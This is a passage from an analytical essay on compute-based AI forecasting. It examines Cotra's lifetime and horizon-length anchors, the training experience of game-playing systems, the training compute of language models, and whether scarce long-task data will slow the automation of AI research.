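This is right for someone who already has the brain's algorithm. For everyone else, the extra factor can represent a different disadvantage, which is that existing learning methods need more computation than the brain to acquire the same ability. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is the speed a computer would need if it already had suitable software. So the argument gives a good reason to think that 10^24 FLOP could be enough some day, but it doesn't show how much computation current neural networks need or when a suitable algorithm will be discovered.

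### Giving a brain-sized system a machine's experience

Carey's 2018 milestone combines a brain's speed with a machine's experience. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after about 2.5 million games, which at an hour each amount to 285 years. If a system as fast as a brain needed the same experience to become generally intelligent, the total would be:

2.5 × 10^6 games × 3,600 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

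That is nine times the lifetime anchor and about 1,400 times what AlphaGo Zero used to play and learn from those games. Carey's own total was a thousand times higher because he put the brain's computing speed at 10^18 FLOP/s.

Carey was unsure whether the milestone was too low or too high. General intelligence might take more examples than Go, because it covers a wider range of situations and the links between actions and results are more complex. But a system that started from human knowledge, as the original AlphaGo did, might need only a tenth as much experience, which would lower the milestone to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the lifetime anchor. He also thought the milestone might be too high because he suspected that simulating a brain takes at least ten times as much computation as the brain's useful work. That reason mostly doesn't apply to the 10^15 FLOP/s figure, which estimates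 the computation needed to match the brain's performance, not to simulate its cells.

A bigger problem is that the milestone depends on the choice of game. Using OpenAI Five's 45,000 years instead of AlphaGo Zero's 285 would put it at 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The milestone also depends on whether one carries over the number of years or the ratio of machine to human experience. AlphaGo Zero's 2.5 million games are about 250 times as many as a person could play in 10,000 hours. If machines need 250 times as much experience as people for everything they learn, that factor should apply to a person's whole upbringing, not only to the time spent on Go.

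| What carries over | Taken from | Multiple of 10^24 FLOP | Estimate for transformative AI (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | KataGo, day 19 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Compute ratio | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4.5 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Years of experience | AlphaGo Zero, when it became superhuman | 9 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Experience ratio | AlphaGo Zero, when it became superhuman | 250 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Years of experience | OpenAI Five | 1,400 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
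| Experience ratio | OpenAI Five | 39,400 | 4 × 10^28 |

The highest estimate is 800,000 times the lowest, although every row assumes the same rate of brain computation and the same upbringing. The lowest estimate is certainly wrong, because AlphaGo Zero used three times that much computation and transformed only Go.

These differences come from a disagreement about how much experience a larger network needs. OpenAI Five performed about 1/16,000 of the brain's computation per second of play. Suppose a developer replaced its network with one that matched the brain's rate. If the larger network needed 16,000 times less play, total compute would stay at about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, as Cannell's model implies. If it needed the same amount of play, as in Carey's milestone, the total would be 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Cotra expected larger networks to need more experience, roughly in proportion to the number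 of parameters raised to the power 0.8. If the number of parameters also grew 16,000-fold, her rule would give about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

These views conflict less than they seem to from the numbers, because they concern different questions. A larger network can often reach a given level of skill with less practice. Cotra's rule estimates how much data it takes to train a larger network properly, and the result should be much more capable than OpenAI Five. A transformative task requires much more skill, so there is no good reason to expect the savings in experience to cancel out the extra compute a larger network needs. The near-cancellation in Dota 2 and Go depended on designers choosing small networks for tasks that small networks could master.

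### Why Cotra raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold

Cotra started from 10^24 FLOP but placed the middle of her range for the lifetime hypothesis about three orders of magnitude higher, at 10^27, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

Her main reason was that machines had needed far more data than a person sees. She credited AlphaStar with 400,000 years of play, or about 10,000 human lifetimes, and OpenAI Five with 7,000 years, or about 200 lifetimes. Neither figure matches the published playing times. At 32 years to a lifetime, OpenAI's 45,000 years are about 1,400 lifetimes, seven times her estimate. AlphaStar's reported 200 years are only six lifetimes, or 75 if each of its twelve learning agents played that long. Even if the roughly 600 agents in DeepMind's first announcement had each played for 200 years, the total would be under 4,000 lifetimes. OpenAI Five probably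 had more experience than AlphaStar, whereas her figures give it fifty times less.

Correcting the figures doesn't undermine Cotra's point that machines need a great deal of experience. But OpenAI Five went through 1,400 lifetimes of play with less than a tenth of the computation in the lifetime anchor. A gap in experience is therefore a reason to raise a compute estimate only if the system also runs at something like the brain's speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would, and she put its speed at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain.

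She gave three other reasons:

- A model that performs ten times as much computation per second usually has about ten times as many parameters, and so needs more data too. Its training takes nearly a hundred times as much computation.
- Manufacturing an artificial object typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its natural counterpart, and she thought training resembled manufacturing. This is one of the loose analogies that Schneider-Joseph criticised.
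- Babies may be born with some understanding of faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to learn or its designers would have to build in.

The experiments with altered video games partly support the last of these. They showed how much people rely on prior knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge is inborn.

Cotra then reduced the probability of compute totals that companies could already afford. She estimated that AlphaStar's training had cost about $1 million, and she thought some company would have spent far more if the result could transform the economy. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to totals up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability she had assigned under the lifetime hypothesis and moved the distribution's midpoint to about 10^28.

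Even then she gave the hypothesis only a 5% weight. She thought it could be true only if a model much smaller than a brain were enough and got feedback within seconds, or if a brain-sized model learned from far less data than existing trends suggested. The market argument is weaker than it looks, because a company has to know how to build a system before it can decide to pay for one. But it counts against the claim that the methods of 2020 would have been enough with slightly more computation.

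### When feedback takes months

The hypotheses that Cotra favoured use her formula for training compute:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

KP^α is the number of learning signals that a model with P parameters needs, F is its computation per second of experience, and H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed for each signal. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces today's discussions of AI "horizons" to this idea.

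For a transformative system, her central values are F = 10^16 FLOP/s and P = 3 × 10^14 parameters, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The number of learning signals is then:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

If each signal takes 32 seconds of experience, the middle of her short range, the total is:

10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

If each signal takes a year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, it is:

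10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Training the same model takes a million times more computation because it needs a million times more experience to get the same number of signals. Cotra's published midpoints, 10^31 and 10^38, are somewhat lower because she combined ranges of values instead of multiplying central ones.

The formula can be tried on OpenAI Five. Its network has 159 million parameters, and Cotra puts its horizon at about two minutes, much shorter than a game, because it won largely through fast, precise fighting and needed only decent long-term strategy. The predicted amount of play is:

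1,700 × (1.59 × 10^8)^0.8 × 120 s ≈ 7.4 × 10^11 s, or about 24,000 years

The true figure was 45,000 years, so the formula's estimate is within a factor of two. The match is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, because she chose K and α partly to fit existing models. Using the formula for transformative AI also means extrapolating to a network two million times larger.

Cotra expected a long horizon mainly because she thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills as quickly as people do. She doubted that anyone could write such a learning method by hand. Developers would instead have to train a model on many examples of learning something new, an approach called meta-learning, and judge it only after each lesson ended. To train a model to pick up unfamiliar video games, for instance, she assumed lessons of one hour and a fairly small model with 3 × 10^9 parameters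 that performs 10^11 FLOP/s:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020 and used about 250 times as much computation as OpenAI Five. Skills that take people months to learn would need lessons that last months.

Later results with reasoning models weaken this argument. In the simple games that Botos and colleagues tested, the models won levels in about as few steps as people. Much of the knowledge and skill they used came from pretraining on text, which gives feedback immediately after each predicted word. Training with such quick feedback seems to have taught them a good deal about how to learn, at least for new tasks that take only minutes.

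Cotra herself listed several ways to shorten the horizon. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward steps that are likely to help later, as adults praise children for doing homework. A slow chain of small steps can also produce a good decision, which the model then learns to reach directly. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. A game of Go might last an hour, but the tree search gave the network better probabilities to copy for every move.

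Most real tasks need a mixture of short and long lessons, and the average length, called the effective horizon, depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, lessons range from one second to 32 years. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest lessons, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation in the second case.

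Nobody knows which mixture is right. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that the hypothesis can't yet provide usable estimates. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while feedback on running a company can take years, which suggests a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But someone learning to run a company also gets useful feedback every day. A model can likewise do most of its learning on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so using the full length of the job in the formula would overstate the computation needed.

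Long projects may also break down into short tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long human experts take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks in February 2026, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The article argues that most year-long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, so AI systems that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on a project of any size. According to the article, this would probably work only in part, because splitting up a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months.

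METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas the effective horizon is the amount of experience behind each learning signal during training. Astral Codex Ten treats METR's measure as evidence about the effective horizon, and rules out Cotra's shortest horizon because models can already do tasks that take hours. But if models that learned mostly from quick feedback can do a day's work, that is evidence for a short effective horizon.

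### What games make easy

A system can also fail to learn a task because nobody can give it enough practice. Karnofsky warns on his blog Cold Takes that computing power may not be the only obstacle, since developers must also find a way for a model to attempt the relevant task a huge number of times. OpenAI Five could play 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months because the game is a computer program. If a system needed that much experience of real laboratory work, a thousand robots working day and night would take 45 years to provide it.

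Some of the practice can happen outside the real world. Swift needed about 50 seconds of real flight, and VPT learned mainly from recordings of people. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn mostly from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end. He calculates that if AlphaStar's hardware could perform 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, it could complete a 30-year upbringing in 140 days, about 80 times faster than real life. This would require learning material that runs faster than real time. An accurate simulator for a chemistry laboratory or a large company would be much harder to build than one for a drone.

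Games also give a system exact feedback on how well it has done. Most important work doesn't, and AI has progressed fastest on the work that does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on software projects that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It expects them to succeed nine times out of ten only on projects that would take a person hours or days. The ratios from games are therefore probably a better guide to programming than to management or scientific judgement.

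This matters less if transformative AI needs only a narrow set of skills. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra lowered her bar from automating nearly all remote work to automating most of AI research and engineering, since that could speed up the development of everything else. Programmers have written a huge amount of code that shows much of their reasoning, whereas published biology experiments leave out much of the thinking behind them. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons. The change makes a transformative task look more like Dota 2, although there is still no score for choosing a worthwhile research question.

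The last objection is that AlphaStar could not adapt. Its parameters stayed fixed during a match, so an opponent who found a weakness in the first game could exploit it in every later game. A professional who loses to an unusual strategy will try to counter it the next day, and most jobs require that kind of adjustment. Continuing to train AlphaStar between games would hardly have helped, because five ten-minute games would add only about one part in two million to its 200 years of play. For a person with 10,000 hours of practice, the same games add about one part in 12,000, and the person can also think about what went wrong.

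The compute ratio doesn't account for the ability to keep learning after training. A human StarCraft II player can keep learning after 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP of practice, while AlphaStar's skill was fixed when its training ended. Being unable to adapt can be a serious problem, as with KataGo, which people could beat repeatedly once they learned its weakness. But a fixed system can also be too strong for adaptation to matter, as the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer found against Ataraxos.

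A system can also adapt without changing its parameters. In the text games with hidden rules, Claude Opus 5.5 improved about as much as the best human player just by reading a record of its earlier attempts. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to AlphaStar than to machines in general. It is less clear how long such a record can replace real learning, because agents that played Othello repeatedly often lost their gains. In her 2022 update, Cotra still saw little evidence that machines could learn complex new skills as efficiently as people. But she had come to think that the first transformative systems might not need to, because a system that learned programming slowly, from an enormous number of examples, could still accelerate AI research.

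## What general-purpose models show

Language models can learn many kinds of work from text, so they are a more direct test of the lifetime anchor than any game-playing system. Developers have trained them with increasing amounts of compute since 2020, and the largest runs have used hundreds of times the anchor's 10^24 FLOP.

### Training runs measured in lifetimes

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

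6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a third of a lifetime, and twice what AlphaGo Zero used. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so training runs had passed one lifetime by April 2022 at the latest. *Compute-intensive models* puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26, at 4.64 × 10^26.

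| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 100 |

These figures differ from the compute ratios for games because nobody has shown that any of these models matches a person across everything a person learns in a lifetime. They also depend on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 used as much compute as five human lifetimes, and at 10^13 FLOP/s it used as much as 50,000.

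Grok 4's training compute is within a factor of two of 10^27 FLOP, the middle of Cotra's range for the lifetime hypothesis. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a training run should have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's as the largest known training run.

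A shortage of chips doesn't explain the delay. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. At that rate, the site could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Developers either chose to use their computation for other things or have not disclosed their largest runs.

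Anthropic's figures suggest that the first explanation is at least partly right. In December 2026 its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. These include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as training on text.

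Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, might be exceptions that used more compute. He used a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 for a bigger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. But he had to lower his earlier guess for the smaller Opus 4 models from 3 × 10^26 to about a quarter of that.

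Outsiders may have overestimated training compute because they assumed that better models must have used more of it. When a developer reveals too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates can't help show whether ability depends on compute, because making them requires assuming that it does.

The final training run is also a shrinking share of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more in total, including experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. At about $300,000 per 10^23 FLOP, a price that fits the range Rahman and colleagues gave for late 2023, $9 billion buys 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A single company's experiments may therefore already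 exceed 10^27 FLOP in a year, though no known training run has.

### What the models could do

METR's measure, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough record of progress. GPT-3 could handle tasks that take a person a few seconds, and GPT-4 tasks that take a few minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, somewhat more than the roughly 12 hours given in Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

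Nesov thinks Opus 4.6 is probably one of the models below 10^26 FLOP. If so, it used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4 and completed tasks more than a hundred times as long. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most recent gains to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run. The developer would still need a great deal of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

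OpenAI's models show that ability can track pretraining loss only loosely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss is better. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, while GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scores 137. o1's higher score comes from its reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure.

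Increasing size alone has had disappointing results in at least one case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Models can now do some things that nearly all people cannot. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

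The research organisation Forethought notes that the same generation of models still needs much more data than a person to learn a new skill, and that what the models learn transfers less well to new situations. Proofs are a good target for training because they are either right or wrong, but there is no such check for good judgement about which experiment to run.

### Whether any of this is transformative

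Cotra's standard was an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, which she took to mean a roughly tenfold increase in world economic growth, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. No large economy is growing nearly that fast. Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, so slow growth doesn't prove that current models lack the ability to have that impact. But current models need far more data than people to learn a new skill, so they are probably not ready to replace most workers.

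Her lower bar from 2022, automating most of AI research and engineering, is closer. Forethought suggests a test for something similar: whether an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought treats this as a point AI has yet to reach.

Judging by the public evidence, neither bar has been met, but outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

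Training GPT-4 took 21 human lifetimes of computation, but the model did not cause a transformation on that scale. The unadjusted anchor of 10^24 FLOP was therefore clearly not enough to produce one with the methods of 2023.

### Words read and computation per word

Splitting the lifetime ratios in two, as with the ratios for games, requires an estimate of how much language a person takes in. Someone who hears speech for five and a half hours a day, at 150 words a minute, hears about 580 million words in 32 years. Reading for an hour a day from the age of six, at 250 words a minute, adds about 140 million. At four tokens for every three words, the total is close to 10^9 tokens.

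The lifetime anchor also covers 10^9 seconds, so a person takes in about one token per second of life, and the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP for each. The split is then:

C ÷ 10^24 = (tokens ÷ 10^9) × (FLOP per token ÷ 10^15)

GPT-4's size and amount of training data are not public, but Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Nesov guesses that Opus 4 uses about 450 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 60 tokens for each of those parameters, or 27 trillion tokens in total.

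| System | Experience, in human lifetimes | Computation per second of human-paced experience, as a fraction of the brain's | Total, in lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 1,400 | 1/16,000 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3 | 300 | 1/950 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15,600 | 1/410 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Nesov's guess) | 27,000 | 1/370 | 73 |

Like OpenAI Five, the language models had far more experience than a person and did far less computation on each piece of it. But Llama did about 40 times as much computation per second of experience as OpenAI Five and had 11 times as many lifetimes of experience, so its total computation was more than 400 times higher. Most of the growth in computation since GPT-3 came from data. Llama used 52 times as many tokens as GPT-3, but only 2.3 times as much computation on each.

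Word counts leave out much of what people learn from, such as sight, touch and trying things out. They also don't account for the wider range of subjects that models learn about. OpenAI Five had less to learn than its human opponents, but a language model has read about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which no person could do in one lifetime. Part of the gap in experience therefore exists because the model learned more, rather than because it learned more slowly.

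Forethought estimates a larger gap, with models training on five to six orders of magnitude more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime. If a person processes 10^9 tokens, that would mean training on 10^14 to 10^15 tokens, at least six times Llama's total. The gap for Llama is about four orders of magnitude. Forethought may be assuming larger recent training sets or less human exposure, but a human total of 10^8 tokens would cover only what a child hears in about four years at the pace assumed here.

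### How forecasters revised their views

Forecasters have had six years to compare Cotra's assumptions with events. The retrospective in Astral Codex Ten concentrates on effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently the best methods use it. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, by an analysis from John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Over five years the difference compounds to:

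(10.7 ÷ 3.6)^5 ≈ 230

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, or threefold. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought a transformative task would be harder to optimise for than a simple benchmark. Later research found that progress is instead faster at the frontier and slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements.

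When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research had earlier identified part of the problem, which was that Cotra used single fixed values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. This made her forecast too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast.

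Cotra estimated compute requirements for the methods of 2020 and expected them to fall as methods improved. If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, a requirement of 10^27 FLOP falls to about 2.7 × 10^26 after five years, which Grok 4 exceeded in 2025. At the measured rate, it falls to about 4 × 10^24, less than GPT-4 used. By either calculation, developers have passed the middle of her range for the lifetime hypothesis without producing transformative AI. That counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because the range was wide and better methods for predicting text may not help equally with transformative tasks.

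The history of language models suggests that her decision to discount amounts of computation that companies could already afford was a mistake. OpenAI could afford GPT-4o's pretraining some time before it knew how to get o1's reasoning from a similar model. If an affordable amount of computation has not yet produced an ability, the reason may be that nobody has found the right method.

Machines' need for many examples was another reason to doubt low estimates of training compute. Language models weakened this objection by learning new tasks from a few examples in their instructions. But bees can also learn from a few examples, so this doesn't show that a system is close to human ability. A better test is whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones with little extra training, as the lifetime hypothesis requires. The rise from minutes to 16 hours in the length of tasks models can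 complete, on METR's measure, suggests that it does, although developers also trained their models on longer coding tasks.

### Whether long tasks will run short of data

People who doubt that this will continue often cite a lack of suitable training data. A six-month software project might involve a million tokens or more of code, test results and discussion, while a typical training document has a few thousand. Finished programs and papers are plentiful, but few people publish the drafts, failed experiments and changes of plan that led to them. Models can't easily write such records themselves, because they would first need to be good at the work.

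The shortage could be severe. Forethought summarises the objection as saying that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. For one kind of job made up of six-month projects, a million examples would contain 500,000 years of work, and 20,000 people would need 25 years to record them.

Forethought responds that developers won't have to teach AI every job with today's methods. AI systems could first become very good at AI research, which happens inside data centres where companies can observe every step. Those systems would then design a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each occupation could record their work for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience per job.

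At 2,000 working hours a year, the 300 years of recordings come to 600,000 hours, or 60 times an expert's 10,000 hours of practice. The plan would still fail with a learner like OpenAI Five, which would need over 600 times as much experience as that.

A method developed on computer tasks would also have to work on other jobs. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method worked for both. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for physics. The argument is convincing for broad methods, but less so for the refinements that make them efficient. KataGo's mixture of deep and quick searches saved computation in Go, but Braun found that it didn't help in chess.

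Forethought expects data to slow progress in two ways. Models learn today's AI methods from millions of human-written articles and programs, and no such library will exist for techniques that AI invents. Developers also improve their data partly by paying human experts for demonstrations, which stops working once the models surpass the experts. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time AI-driven improvement takes. It then expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year, even though many companies will be reluctant to hand over data that gives them an advantage.

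Another concern is that some new algorithms help only in larger training runs. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would find fewer improvements than past trends suggest. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He calls on companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

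The two sides disagree less about the first step, automating AI research. Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay it, because few records show good research judgement and reinforcement learning still transfers poorly between tasks. One reader of its article added that good judgement in a fast-moving field may require learning from a few new results, as people do, in which case AI would need to learn efficiently before it could take over the research meant to give it that ability.

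Forethought replies to such objections that AI could compensate with speed, numbers and wide knowledge while people handled the parts with little data. That seems plausible for engineering, where models already complete day-long tasks and can test their own work. It is less certain for choosing research directions, where mistakes take longer to show. Forethought is unsure how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. Threefold yearly gains in computational efficiency don't measure this, because a method can save computation without needing fewer examples.
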